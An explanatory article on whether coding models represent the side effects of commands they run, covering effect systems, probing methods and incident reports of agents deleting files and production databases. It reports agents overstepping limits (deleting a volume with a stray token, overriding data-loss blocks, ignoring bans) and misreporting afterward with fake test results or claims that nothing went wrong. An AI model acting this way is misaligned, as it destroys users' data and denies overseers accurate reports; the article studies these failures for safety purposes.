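# Do Code-Writing Models Represent the Side Effects of the Programs They Produce?

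## What counts as a side effect and as a representation of one

A side effect is any change a program makes outside the value it returns. A program that adds two numbers and returns the sum has no side effects, but appending the sum to a log file would be one. Deleting a directory, installing a package and sending a request over a network are also side effects. People run programs largely to make changes like these, but the ones nobody asked for cause trouble.

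Language models now run programs as well as write them. A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase in a loop, issuing commands and edits and reading the results. Agents have already destroyed data. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents use the filesystem, argues that neither they nor their users can reliably predict what a tool call will do to files before it runs. The paper gives the example of `make`, a standard command for building a project, which can start a chain of scripts, one of which may leak and corrupt the user's private key.

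When a model writes a command that has side effects, it might compute some estimate of what the command will change, separately from the task it is doing. Or it might only have learned to write this sort of command in this sort of situation. Most transcripts would look the same either way. The difference matters to an approver, meaning the person, rule set or model that decides whether a proposed command may run. A monitor could in principle read an internal estimate of the consequences before any damage occurs, but only if the model computes one.

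### Side effects in programming-language theory

*Effect System*, a chapter in the manual of the programming language Flix, defines a "pure" function as one that has no side effects and always returns the same value for the same arguments. Such a function cannot access the file system or the network, but it may modify memory internally. Leijen (2014), in *Koka*, gives the example of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers by repeatedly overwriting two memory cells. The compiler treats this function as free of effects because no caller can observe those cells.

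Most useful programs are not pure, but ordinary types don't show this. The type `int → int` specifies a function's input and output, but not whether the function also writes to a file. Lucassen's MIT doctoral thesis, *Types and Effects* (1987), proposed languages in which every expression has an effect as well as a type. The type describes the value the expression may return, the effect describes the changes it may make, and a region identifies the part of the program's state that those changes touch. Lucassen wanted programmers to be able to mix functional code, which has no side effects, with imperative code, which may have them, while the compiler kept track of which was which. Checkers of this kind are called effect systems.

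In Leijen's language, Koka, a function that squares an integer has the type `int → total int`, where `total` means that it has no effects. If the function also contains a print statement, the compiler infers `int → io int`, even though the function returns the same number. A function also has the effects of any function it calls, so every function that calls one that writes a file has that effect too. Flix's *Primitive Effects* calls the `IO` effect "viral" for this reason, where `IO` stands for any interaction with the world outside the program.

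Effect systems count more than changes as side effects. In Flix, `IO` also covers actions that only read from the outside world, such as getting the current time. In *safely typing algebraic effects*, a post on the blog of a research team at the French institute INRIA, an expression has a side effect if its behavior depends on its context. This broad definition suits a compiler, which must determine whether it can safely skip a computation or run it twice. An approver cares first about what will change, so for that purpose a write, a deletion or an outgoing message is a side effect, but a plain read is not.

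Effect systems are also deliberately conservative. They track "things that may happen", in the words of Grossman's lecture slides *Type-and-Effect Systems* (2012), so a function that writes a file only on Tuesdays has the same effect type as one that writes it every time it runs.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents, which write their actions in a restricted form of Scala. The compiler tracks which capabilities a piece of code can reach, such as a particular file handle or network access, and rejects the code before it runs if it uses a capability that its type does not declare. In the paper's experiments, agents wrote code in this form with no significant loss in task performance. But coding agents mostly work through a shell, and a shell command has no effect type, so anyone who wants to know what it will change has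 to work that out from its text and surroundings.

### A configuration loader

Suppose a user asks an agent to load a program's settings, and the agent calls this function:

```
def load_config(path):
    config = parse(read_file(path))
    write_file("config.cache", config)
    send_usage_report(path)
    return config
```

The configuration is the return value, and reading the file changes nothing. The function then does two things that outlast the call: it writes a cache, so that later loads go faster, and it sends a report of its own use to some server. Flix lists a function's effects after a backslash, and in that style the signature would be:

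```
def loadConfig(path: String): Config \ { FileRead, FileWrite, IO }
```

The user asked only for the settings, so the cache and the report are both incidental effects, meaning effects the user did not request. If the user had written "load the settings and cache them for next time", the cache would be an intended effect and only the report would be incidental. The code and its effect type are the same in both cases. An effect system can therefore list the effects but cannot determine which are intended, and an approver who sees the command without the request cannot determine this either.

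The line between intended and incidental effects is not always clear. A user who asks for a bug fix is asking for edits to source files, even without naming any, but whether they also want a new changelog entry is a matter of judgment. Whether an effect is incidental is also separate from whether it is harmful. Most caches do no harm, and an intended deletion can be a disaster if the user was wrong about what the directory held.

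### Intention, command and outcome

The model's intended effect, the effect its command would have in a given workspace, and what happened when the command ran are usually the same, but they can differ. A command's effect depends on the workspace as well as on its text. For example, the configuration loader creates `config.cache` in an empty directory, overwrites any older file of that name, and fails in a read-only directory.

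An agent can intend an edit that its command does not carry out. *Reading an impending file overwrite*, Sarfati's report from the company Goodfire, records a real example from an agent working on a bug in a documentation tool. The agent wrote a script to patch a source file and its test, but put a stray `cd /` in front. The script started in the wrong directory, could not find the file and crashed without changing any files. At the next step the agent tried to make the same edit, running the script without the stray command, and three existing files changed.

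A command and its outcome differ mostly because conditions change between the prediction and the run. Another process may delete the file first, the disk may fill up, or the server may be down. A dry run captures the commands but not their outcomes. In the version that Flix's *FileSystem* describes, the program's writes go to a log instead of the disk, while its reads proceed as normal. The log gives a fair but imperfect account of what the program would do, because a program that writes a file and then checks for it will not find it and may take another branch. Flix also has a mode that holds the writes in memory, where later reads can find them. *ETAS* (2026), a language for building agent systems, makes a related distinction in its rules, which give one meaning to an operation that an agent requests and another to an operation that the host machine commits.

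Observed effects, the changes recorded while a command runs, are the strongest evidence, but a record covers only the places that the recording program checks. Sarfati's harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls and returns their output, compared the files in the repository with a snapshot from the start of the episode. This comparison catches an overwritten source file but would miss the configuration loader's usage report.

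### Inside a coding agent

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, the activations, in a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token has a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads from that vector and adds to it:

```
h(layer n) = h(layer n−1) + u(layer n)
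```

The term u is what the layer adds, which it computes from the vectors at this token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the newest token into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Designs vary, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the model in Sarfati's experiment, runs four residual streams side by side and merges them at certain points into one vector of 4,096 numbers per token.

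The activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so if a researcher reads them just before a command begins, the words of the command cannot have affected them.

In an agent loop, the model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools as text. It may write some reasoning before it writes a tool call, such as a shell command. An approver, if there is one, reviews the call before the harness runs it. The harness then appends the command's output to the text, and the model continues from there until it replies without calling a tool. The model has no direct access to the disk, so its information about this workspace has to come from the text so far: the request, file listings, and the output of earlier commands. If that text doesn't show that `config.cache` already exists, the model can at best represent the overwrite as likely.

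### Linear probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself alone. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight and adds up the results. In the usual form, logistic regression, it then squeezes the sum into a probability:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))
```

Here w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. When w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5; at 2 it is 0.88, and at −2 it is 0.12. Training chooses w and b so that p is high for commands that overwrote a file, for example, and low for commands that did not. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses the multi-class version, softmax(Ah + b), which reduces to the formula above when there are two classes, with w equal to the difference between the two rows of the matrix A. Geometrically, w is a direction in the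 space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Take six commands. Three of them overwrote a file, and the probe gives these 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The other three changed nothing and get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one overwrite and one harmless command:

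| Overwrite's score | Against 0.6 | Against 0.3 | Against 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | higher | higher | higher |
| 0.7 | higher | higher | higher |
| 0.4 | lower | higher | higher |

The overwrite scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

An alarm needs a threshold to operate, although AUROC is calculated without one. With the threshold set at 0.5, the probe in the example misses one overwrite and flags one harmless command. AUROC also does not depend on how rare the positive cases are, which can make a monitor look better than it is. If 10 of 1,000 commands delete something that matters, a threshold that catches 9 of them and flags 5 percent of the rest produces about 50 false alarms, and the AUROC may still be excellent.

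### Three tests for a representation

Even if a probe scores 0.95 on commands it was not trained on, the model may not represent their side effects. Its activations could carry the information without the model using it, just as tree rings carry information about a tree's age that the tree does not use. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a philosophy paper, gives the tree-ring example and holds that, to represent something, a state must also figure in further operations that are sensitive to what the state is about. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, which require that the system use the information to perform its task and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. The paper would drop the requirement about misrepresentation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation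 alone do not explain anything.

For side effects, these ideas come down to three tests:

1. The effect is readable from the activations.
2. The signal is specific to the effect. It does not merely reflect the kind of command, the topic or the intention.
3. The model uses the signal when it acts.

A successful probe shows only that a label can be read from the model's activations. Commands that delete files tend to contain `rm`, to come late in a job and to follow talk of clutter, and a probe can score highly by picking up any of these cues. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, points out that researchers train the probe separately, after the model, and that nothing in the procedure checks whether the model uses what the probe finds. In one experiment the review describes, Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy built training data in which a linguistic property never varied,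 so that it could not help a model with its task. They found that a probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

Intention is the hardest cue to rule out. An agent that sets out to edit a file usually does edit it, so a detector of intentions will score nearly as well as a detector of effects. The failed patch in Sarfati's episode is a case of intention without effect. A high probe score there could mean that the model correctly represented what it was trying to do, or that it represented an effect and got it wrong, as Harding's criterion allows. No single case can decide between these readings, but a set of cases could if the intention stayed fixed while visible facts about the workspace changed the effect. For example, the same cleanup request could come with a file listing that shows an empty directory in one version and last year's accounts in the other.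 Incidental effects are the most informative cases because they occur without an intention to produce them.

Which of these criteria an approver needs depends on the purpose. An alarm needs a representation that is readable and specific enough to keep working when the agent runs unfamiliar commands. Supporting the claim that a model takes consequences into account also requires showing that the model uses the representation.

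### Controls and interventions

Even when a probe can read a property from a model's activations, the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of an early language model called ELMo. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

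| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate, but the larger one does almost as well on nonsense labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still defines the measure the same way and gives the same warning about high accuracy.

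Belinkov notes that control tasks of this design suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences, which shell commands more closely resemble. A common substitute is to shuffle the labels "overwrote a file" and "did not" among the training commands and retrain the probe. Its AUROC on new commands should then be close to 0.5. In Sarfati's experiment, ten such probes averaged 0.494. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied the same kind of check to models that compute the parity of a sequence. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 percent accuracy, while the real ones reached at least 99.97 percent.

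A near-chance score on shuffled labels is only weak evidence that a probe is sound. Labels assigned at random to individual commands contain no pattern that generalizes to new commands, so even a probe with a huge capacity for memorizing will score near 0.5. The check does catch errors such as test cases leaking into the training set, but it misses a probe that has learned to detect `rm`, because shuffling makes that cue, like every other, uninformative about the label.

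A stricter control shuffles labels only among examples that share the suspected cue. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, a gap that position cannot explain. For shell commands, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels separately within each type of command, such as `rm` commands or Python scripts.

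The most direct remedy for a lack of specificity is a matched control, a comparison case that shares the surface features of a positive case but lacks the property under test. For a Python script that overwrites a file, the control is a Python script that overwrites nothing and comes from a similar point in a similar job. Matching works only for the features that the experimenter thought to match. Intention is hard to match because two agents with the same aim in the same sort of workspace tend to produce the same effect, so it is difficult to find a case with the same intention but without the effect.

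Neither shuffling nor matching bears on use. For that, researchers intervene: they change the activations and watch what the model does. They can remove the probe's direction from the vector, or push the vector along it by some amount α:

```
removal:  h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w
push:     h′ = h + αw
```

After removal, w·h′ is zero, so the probe gives the same output for every command. If the model was relying on the signal, removing it should make an agent told to leave existing files alone overwrite them more often, and amplifying it should make the agent avoid or ask about commands it would otherwise have run.

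Experiments of this kind on language have had mixed results. According to Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe in 2018 to adjust a model's activations for grammatical number, and the model improved on tests of subject-verb agreement. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech and found that removing a property could have little effect on the model's performance even when the property was easy to probe for.

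A null result of that sort needs care, because a model may encode the same information along several directions, and removing one leaves the others. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained fresh probes and removed their directions. *Refit the Probe* warns against relying on the removal of one direction, with the subtitle "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test." A positive result can also mislead, because a large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model's behavior. The fair comparison is a push of the same size in a random direction.

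## Accidental deletions and overwrites by coding agents

Nobody was reading the models' activations when coding agents destroyed real files, so the remaining evidence is the commands, the logs, and what users and agents wrote afterwards. These records can often show which fact an agent lacked or which command it misused, but they provide much less evidence about what the model computed before it acted.

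### A study of 290 public reports

*Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* contains the first systematic study of such cases. The researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026: 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 posts on product forums, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack an agent. The other 83 described weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

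The researchers read 100 reports to settle their definitions. An agent then labelled all 290 reports. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest.

The figures on damage come from the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding reports that lacked the relevant detail. Agents overwrote or otherwise wrote to files wrongly in 44 percent of them, deleted files in 39 percent and leaked secrets in 17 percent. Overwrites can do as much damage as deletions, though they get less press coverage. One agent needed to set a single variable in a file of credentials and replaced the whole file with that line. Another replaced a 20,000-line file with a snippet. In 42 percent of reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files (15 percent), the user's other files (14 percent) or secrets (13 percent). Of the reports that stated whether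 the user recovered the data, 40 percent described a permanent loss of some or all of it.

The researchers also recorded how the agent reacted. In 68 percent of the reports where they could tell, it carried on as if nothing were wrong. In one of these, right after erasing a file, it announced that no problems had occurred. The agent recognized the harm and apologized in 21 percent, and misreported what had happened in 11 percent, for instance by producing fake test results or inventing recovery steps. The paper calls the misreports lies, which presumes that the model had the truth available when it wrote them, but a model that fills a gap with plausible text would leave the same record.

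For causes, the researchers used all 290 reports and allowed several causes for each. They blamed the model in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review in 105. The model's share breaks down as follows:

| Cause assigned to the model | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deletes files when asked to archive them |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Deletes all project code when asked to delete only the files it had created |
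| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Malformed quoting wipes a drive |
| Ignored instructions | 38 | Drops saved work despite a written ban on that command |
| Instructions lost from context | 28 | Forgets the user's rules after the harness shortens a long session |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Follows an attacker's text in a web page or project file |

These labels compare the action with what the user wanted, so they do not distinguish an agent that failed to predict a deletion from one that predicted it and went ahead. For example, an agent that deletes a folder it should have archived may have understood the task as deleting it.

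The harness and user figures show that approvers often have little information on which to base a decision. Filters that inspect the text of a command contributed to 52 reports, partly because a rule that blocks `rm` does not block Python's `os.remove`. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. One prompt showed only the first of several chained commands. Another asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the user or the settings had approved everything in advance. The researchers propose YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review.

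### Why the percentages are not rates

Users have no reason to open a GitHub issue when an agent notices it is about to delete the wrong folder and stops. Suppose, for illustration, that agents come close to running a harmful command 1,000 times, recognize the danger 980 times and miss it 20 times. If users report all 20 misses, every report will describe an agent that failed to recognize the danger, although agents recognized it 98 percent of the time. The 68 percent figure therefore describes what agents do after harm that somebody noticed and reported, and it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail to foresee harm.

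The sample is skewed in other ways too. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, and both take complaints through public GitHub trackers, so the counts cannot be used to rank products by safety. The sample also includes cases that security researchers engineered. The reports end in March 2026, so they concern older models than some of the incidents below. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety documentation for a model whose deletions made news in July 2026, reports that the model attempted actions the user had not asked for, but at low absolute rates.

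The study is better evidence for a weaker claim, that agents sometimes cause large changes without any sign that they noticed. A few dozen well-documented cases would be enough to establish that.

### Four kinds of failure

An agent can arrive at a ruinous command in at least four ways:

- **A missing fact about the machine.** Nothing in the agent's text shows, for example, that a folder is really a link to another folder.
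- **A wrong belief about the target.** The agent takes a production database, the live one that customers use, for a test copy. "Belief" here means only the information it acts on.
- **A misread command.** The agent has the right target in view but is wrong about what the command will do to it.
- **A foreseen effect that did not stop the agent.** It predicted the deletion and issued the command anyway.

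The difference matters for reading warnings from a model's activations. If the model foresaw the effect, its activations contain a prediction to find. If the model lacked a fact, a probe could at most detect a general sense that recursive deletion is risky. If the model had a wrong belief about the target, it might represent the deletion accurately without representing that it was deleting the company's customer records.

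### The Windows junctions

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a mirror, meaning a second copy, of a project on a Windows computer. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the project was software for analysing historical stock-options data, and the agent had completed most of its other repairs successfully. The developer described the loss on Reddit but has since deleted the post, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes. The fullest retelling is by Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. It gives this sequence:

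1. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place.
2. It wrote a script of its own to delete the old copy.
3. The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk.
4. The script left the junctions themselves alone, but went through them and deleted what it found on the other side, which was the working project.

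The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer took the remaining 48,218 to be live project files. The deletion took 103 seconds. It also affected the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. After the script had finished, the agent wrote, in translation, "Craig, stop and read. I broke something." Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

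The best explanation for this case is that the agent did not know the mirror contained links. It intended to delete the mirror, and the same script would have been harmless on a mirror without links. But if the agent had read an earlier directory listing that marked those 614 entries as junctions, it had the information it needed, and its error was misreading its own script, which did not stop at links. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the agent had seen such a listing.

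They also attribute the error to different things. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a news item on the French site Developpez, says the script did not recognize the links, while SC Media UK writes that the AI did not recognize them. The log supports the claim about the script, but the claim about the model is an inference from it, since a model could correctly represent what a junction is and still write a script that does not check for one. The 290-report study lists an earlier case in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing working copies of a project and permanently deleted the user's Windows profile folders.

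### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for their bookings. Its founder published a long account about 30 hours after an agent deleted its production database on a Friday in April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. As Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, tells it, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the company's rehearsal copy of its systems, when it met a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent then sent Railway a request whose core was:

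```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so the deletion erased them too. It took nine seconds, and the newest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

Press accounts differ from Crane's in several places. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. Crane mentions no misunderstanding and describes an agent that ran into an obstacle and chose a drastic way around it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. Both report a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's text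 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without saying clearly whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored the old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records. Mallett adds that the company recovered its data two days later, which Crane could not yet have known.

This one request involved several failures. The agent almost certainly foresaw that it would delete a volume, since it wrote `volumeDelete`, but it went ahead anyway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, although the rule's wording was about the version-control program git. The agent seems to have been mistaken about the target, which held production data. It later wrote that it had guessed "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only". It also had not looked up where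 Railway stored the backups.

An approver looking at the request would have seen that it deleted a volume, but not whether the volume belonged to staging or production, because its identifier is only a string of letters and digits.

### A live database in the shadow slot

In July 2026 the developer of a personal website gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the site's live database, hosted by a company called Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reconstructs what followed. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases, and it ran a command of this form:

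```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url "<address of the live database>"
```

The command compares two versions of a database's structure, and its name suggests that it only reads. To compare them, older versions of Prisma replay the project's full history of structural changes, called migrations, in a scratch copy called the shadow database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent had set the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of migrations.

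The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted nearly 130 records of tools that the site covered, along with users, reviews and ratings. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old migrations did not include them. The developer could recover or rebuild most of the content.

According to Antipov's headline, the model confused the live environment with a test one. The agent may have known that Prisma empties the shadow database and thought that the address pointed to something disposable. It may instead have known that the address was the live database and wrongly thought that Prisma would only consult it. The command is equally consistent with both explanations, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) sensibly reports only that the agent supplied the production address as the disposable database.

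The two explanations call for different remedies. A warning about what the option does would help an agent that misread the command, while a clear label on the database would help one that mistook the target. Madden argues that such disasters are failures of tools more than of agents, and presents a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the new design would have prevented this deletion under either explanation.

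### The unescaped tilde

In Unix shells, a tilde on its own stands for the user's home directory. It is also a legal name for a file or folder. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series by a company that sells isolated environments for agents, recounts a GitHub issue from November 2025 in which Claude Code had created a directory literally named `~` by mistake. Later it tried to clean up:

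```
agent wrote:   rm -rf ~
shell ran:     rm -rf /home/user
safe version:  rm -rf ./~
```

The name of the home directory is illustrative. The shell replaces the tilde with the path to the user's home directory before `rm` starts, so the command targeted everything in that directory. The 290-report study lists the same issue but gives the command as `rm -rf *`. Docker's version fits the outcome better, because a shell does not expand a tilde that comes from matching a wildcard.

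This is the clearest example of a misread command. The agent correctly identified a stray directory and its name, and removing it was sensible. Its only mistake was about how the shell would interpret one character.

A better-known deletion from December 2025 looks similar but is harder to explain. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, and the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but the fourth is the home directory, and no stray folder explains why the agent included it. Docker offers several guesses, including that the model copied a pattern from its training data, but says that nobody knows.

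The files a command deletes can depend on the shell's variables and current folder, and agents sometimes get these wrong. Willison (2026) quoted an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI for a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, mostly when it had full access and no sandbox. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's location, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. In a case from the 290-report study, the user interrupted Claude Code, and the shell was no longer in the build subfolder where the agent had been working. The agent's next `rm -rf *` ran at the top of the project instead. The command would have been right in the subfolder, so this is another case in which the agent lacked a fact about the machine.

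### Deletions that the agent had in view

Some of the study's reports are hard to describe as failures of prediction. One agent used `git restore` specifically to discard a user's unrelated, unsaved changes, so that it could submit a "clean" set of edits. In another session, Codex deleted the entire project directory four times, despite explicit instructions not to delete. The model may not have predicted the first deletion, but by the fourth, its context should have contained three examples of what the command did, unless the harness had dropped them to save space.

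OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, which reviews complaints about the company's own agent, describes a milder version. When an edit would not apply, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again. This works unless something interrupts the agent between the two steps, in which case the file is lost. The model evidently planned for the deletion, since it also planned the replacement, but it did not plan for an interruption.

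Agents can delete data even when a tool warns them of the loss. Madden points out that when Prisma and similar programs block a dangerous command, their error messages often include the option that overrides the block, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to finish a job may add it. Madden attributes one loss of 87 tables to this pattern, in a session that began with a request about a single field. The project's settings file pointed to the production database, so the agent may have accepted the data loss without knowing that it would affect production data.

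### What an apology can show

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of verifying. Crane presents this as a confession "on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating the details with caution, since some of them come from the chatbot.

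When the model wrote its explanation, its input already included the request, the news that production data was gone, and a question from an unhappy user. That was enough to infer what a careless agent would have been thinking. A model that had computed nothing about the volume's contents could therefore write "I guessed" as fluently as one that had weighed the risk and gone ahead.

Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of the user's post about the December 2025 deletion, includes a diagnosis from Claude that begins by examining the user's log. Claude writes that "the Claude Code instance" had accidentally included the home directory, as though describing somebody else. Evidently, a model needs only the log to produce such an explanation, even though "accidentally" is a claim about the earlier agent's state of mind and the log contains only the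 command.

A model's explanation of a deletion, if written in the same session, might contain some information about what the model computed before the command, since later tokens draw on earlier activations. But a reader can't tell from the wording whether it does. To check, a researcher would need those earlier activations and a tested way of reading them.

An accidental deletion or overwrite doesn't establish whether the model represented the harm. The model might have represented the harm and given it too little weight, represented a harmless outcome because it had the wrong facts, or produced a familiar-looking command without estimating its consequences at all. The logs can narrow this down because they record which facts were in the text.

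### Acting on outdated information

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) audited ordinary sessions instead of complaints, which avoids some of the selection bias in public reports. The researchers sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. A model searched these for chains of events in which an agent relied on an earlier fact, evidence appeared that the fact no longer applied, and something visibly went wrong. The model found 60 such chains. After checking the cited passages and the order of events, the researchers kept 40, which they still call candidates.

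One session can contain several chains, so the 40 percent figure is not the share of sessions that went badly. The consequences also include failed tasks and corrections by the user, as well as unsafe changes. The finding is mainly about a type of error in which agents kept acting on an old fact after they had seen, or could have seen, evidence against it. So an agent can hold a wrong belief about its target even when the correct information is in its context.

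The paper also gives a way to test whether a particular piece of information drives an action. Suppose an agent has a stored note that a branch, one line of a project's development, is unprotected. It plans a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of that branch. The researchers change or remove that one note, keep everything else fixed, and ask the agent to plan again. In simplified notation, where P is the planner, T the task, S the stored notes it has retrieved and S′ the same notes with one altered, the note is "decision-critical" if:

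```
P(T, S′) ≠ P(T, S)
```

The note counts as the cause of a failure if it is wrong or does not apply, the agent would have acted differently with the correct version, and the agent's action was incorrect or unsafe. A model's output varies from run to run, so the comparison must allow for plans that would have differed even with the same note.

Peng and colleagues built a system around this test. It finds the relevant notes, checks them against the machine or asks the developer, and has the agent plan again. They evaluated it on a benchmark of 150 coding cases. When the stored notes were corrupted, the ordinary agent acted correctly 38.7 percent of the time, while the agent with the checking system did so 93.3 percent of the time and took no unsafe actions. Much of the apparent recklessness in these tests therefore came from bad information that a check could correct.

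The same test could distinguish between explanations for an incident such as PocketOS. A researcher would rerun the session several times with one added line stating that the volume held production data. If the agent still sent the deletion request, the deletion could not be explained by the agent not knowing what the volume held. If it stopped, the added fact would have made the difference, but the test would not show whether the model had formed any expectation about the volume's contents in the original session.

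## Asking models to predict what a program will do

The simplest way to find out whether a model expects a consequence is to ask it. In execution prediction, a model reads code and an input, then predicts the result without running the code. The result can be the returned value, the values of the variables at some point, or the error that stops the program. Researchers then run the code and compare the actual result with the prediction. These tests record correct predictions as well as misses, whereas public incident reports mostly record misses.

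### A returned value and a changed list

Suppose a model must predict what this Python code does:

```
def best_score(scores):
    scores.sort()
    write_file("scores.txt", scores)
    return scores[-1]

names  = ["Ana", "Ben", "Cleo"]
scores = [70, 95, 80]
best   = best_score(scores)
```

The function returns 95, the highest score, which a model could guess from the function's name. But the call also makes two changes that remain after it returns. `scores.sort()` rearranges the caller's list, which becomes `[70, 80, 95]`. The names keep their old order, so later code that matches names to scores by position will give Ben 80 points instead of 95. The function also replaces whatever `scores.txt` contained.

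If the programmer had used `sorted(scores)`, which makes a new list, the function would still return 95 but leave the caller's list unchanged. Comparing the two versions therefore isolates the change to the list. A model that misses this difference would still get full marks on a test that scores only the returned value.

Errors also affect what a program changes. If one score is missing and the list contains `None`, the sort fails and the program stops before it reaches the file, much like the failed patch in Sarfati's episode.

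### CRUXEval and altered inputs

The best-known test of execution prediction is CRUXEval (Gu et al., 2024). *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a benchmark that builds on CRUXEval, describes it as 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines each. The model predicts a function's output from its input, or an input from its output. *SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025) extended the idea to eight kinds of program, including buggy code and C++ programs whose output depends on the compiler. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, averaged 59 points out of 100 overall but only 18 on the compiler-dependent programs.

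Newer models get almost everything right on CRUXEval. In April 2026, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested how well those scores hold up under small changes. They took 684 of the functions, generated ten altered inputs for each, and ran the code to get the correct answers. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Functions with every answer right |
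|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 |

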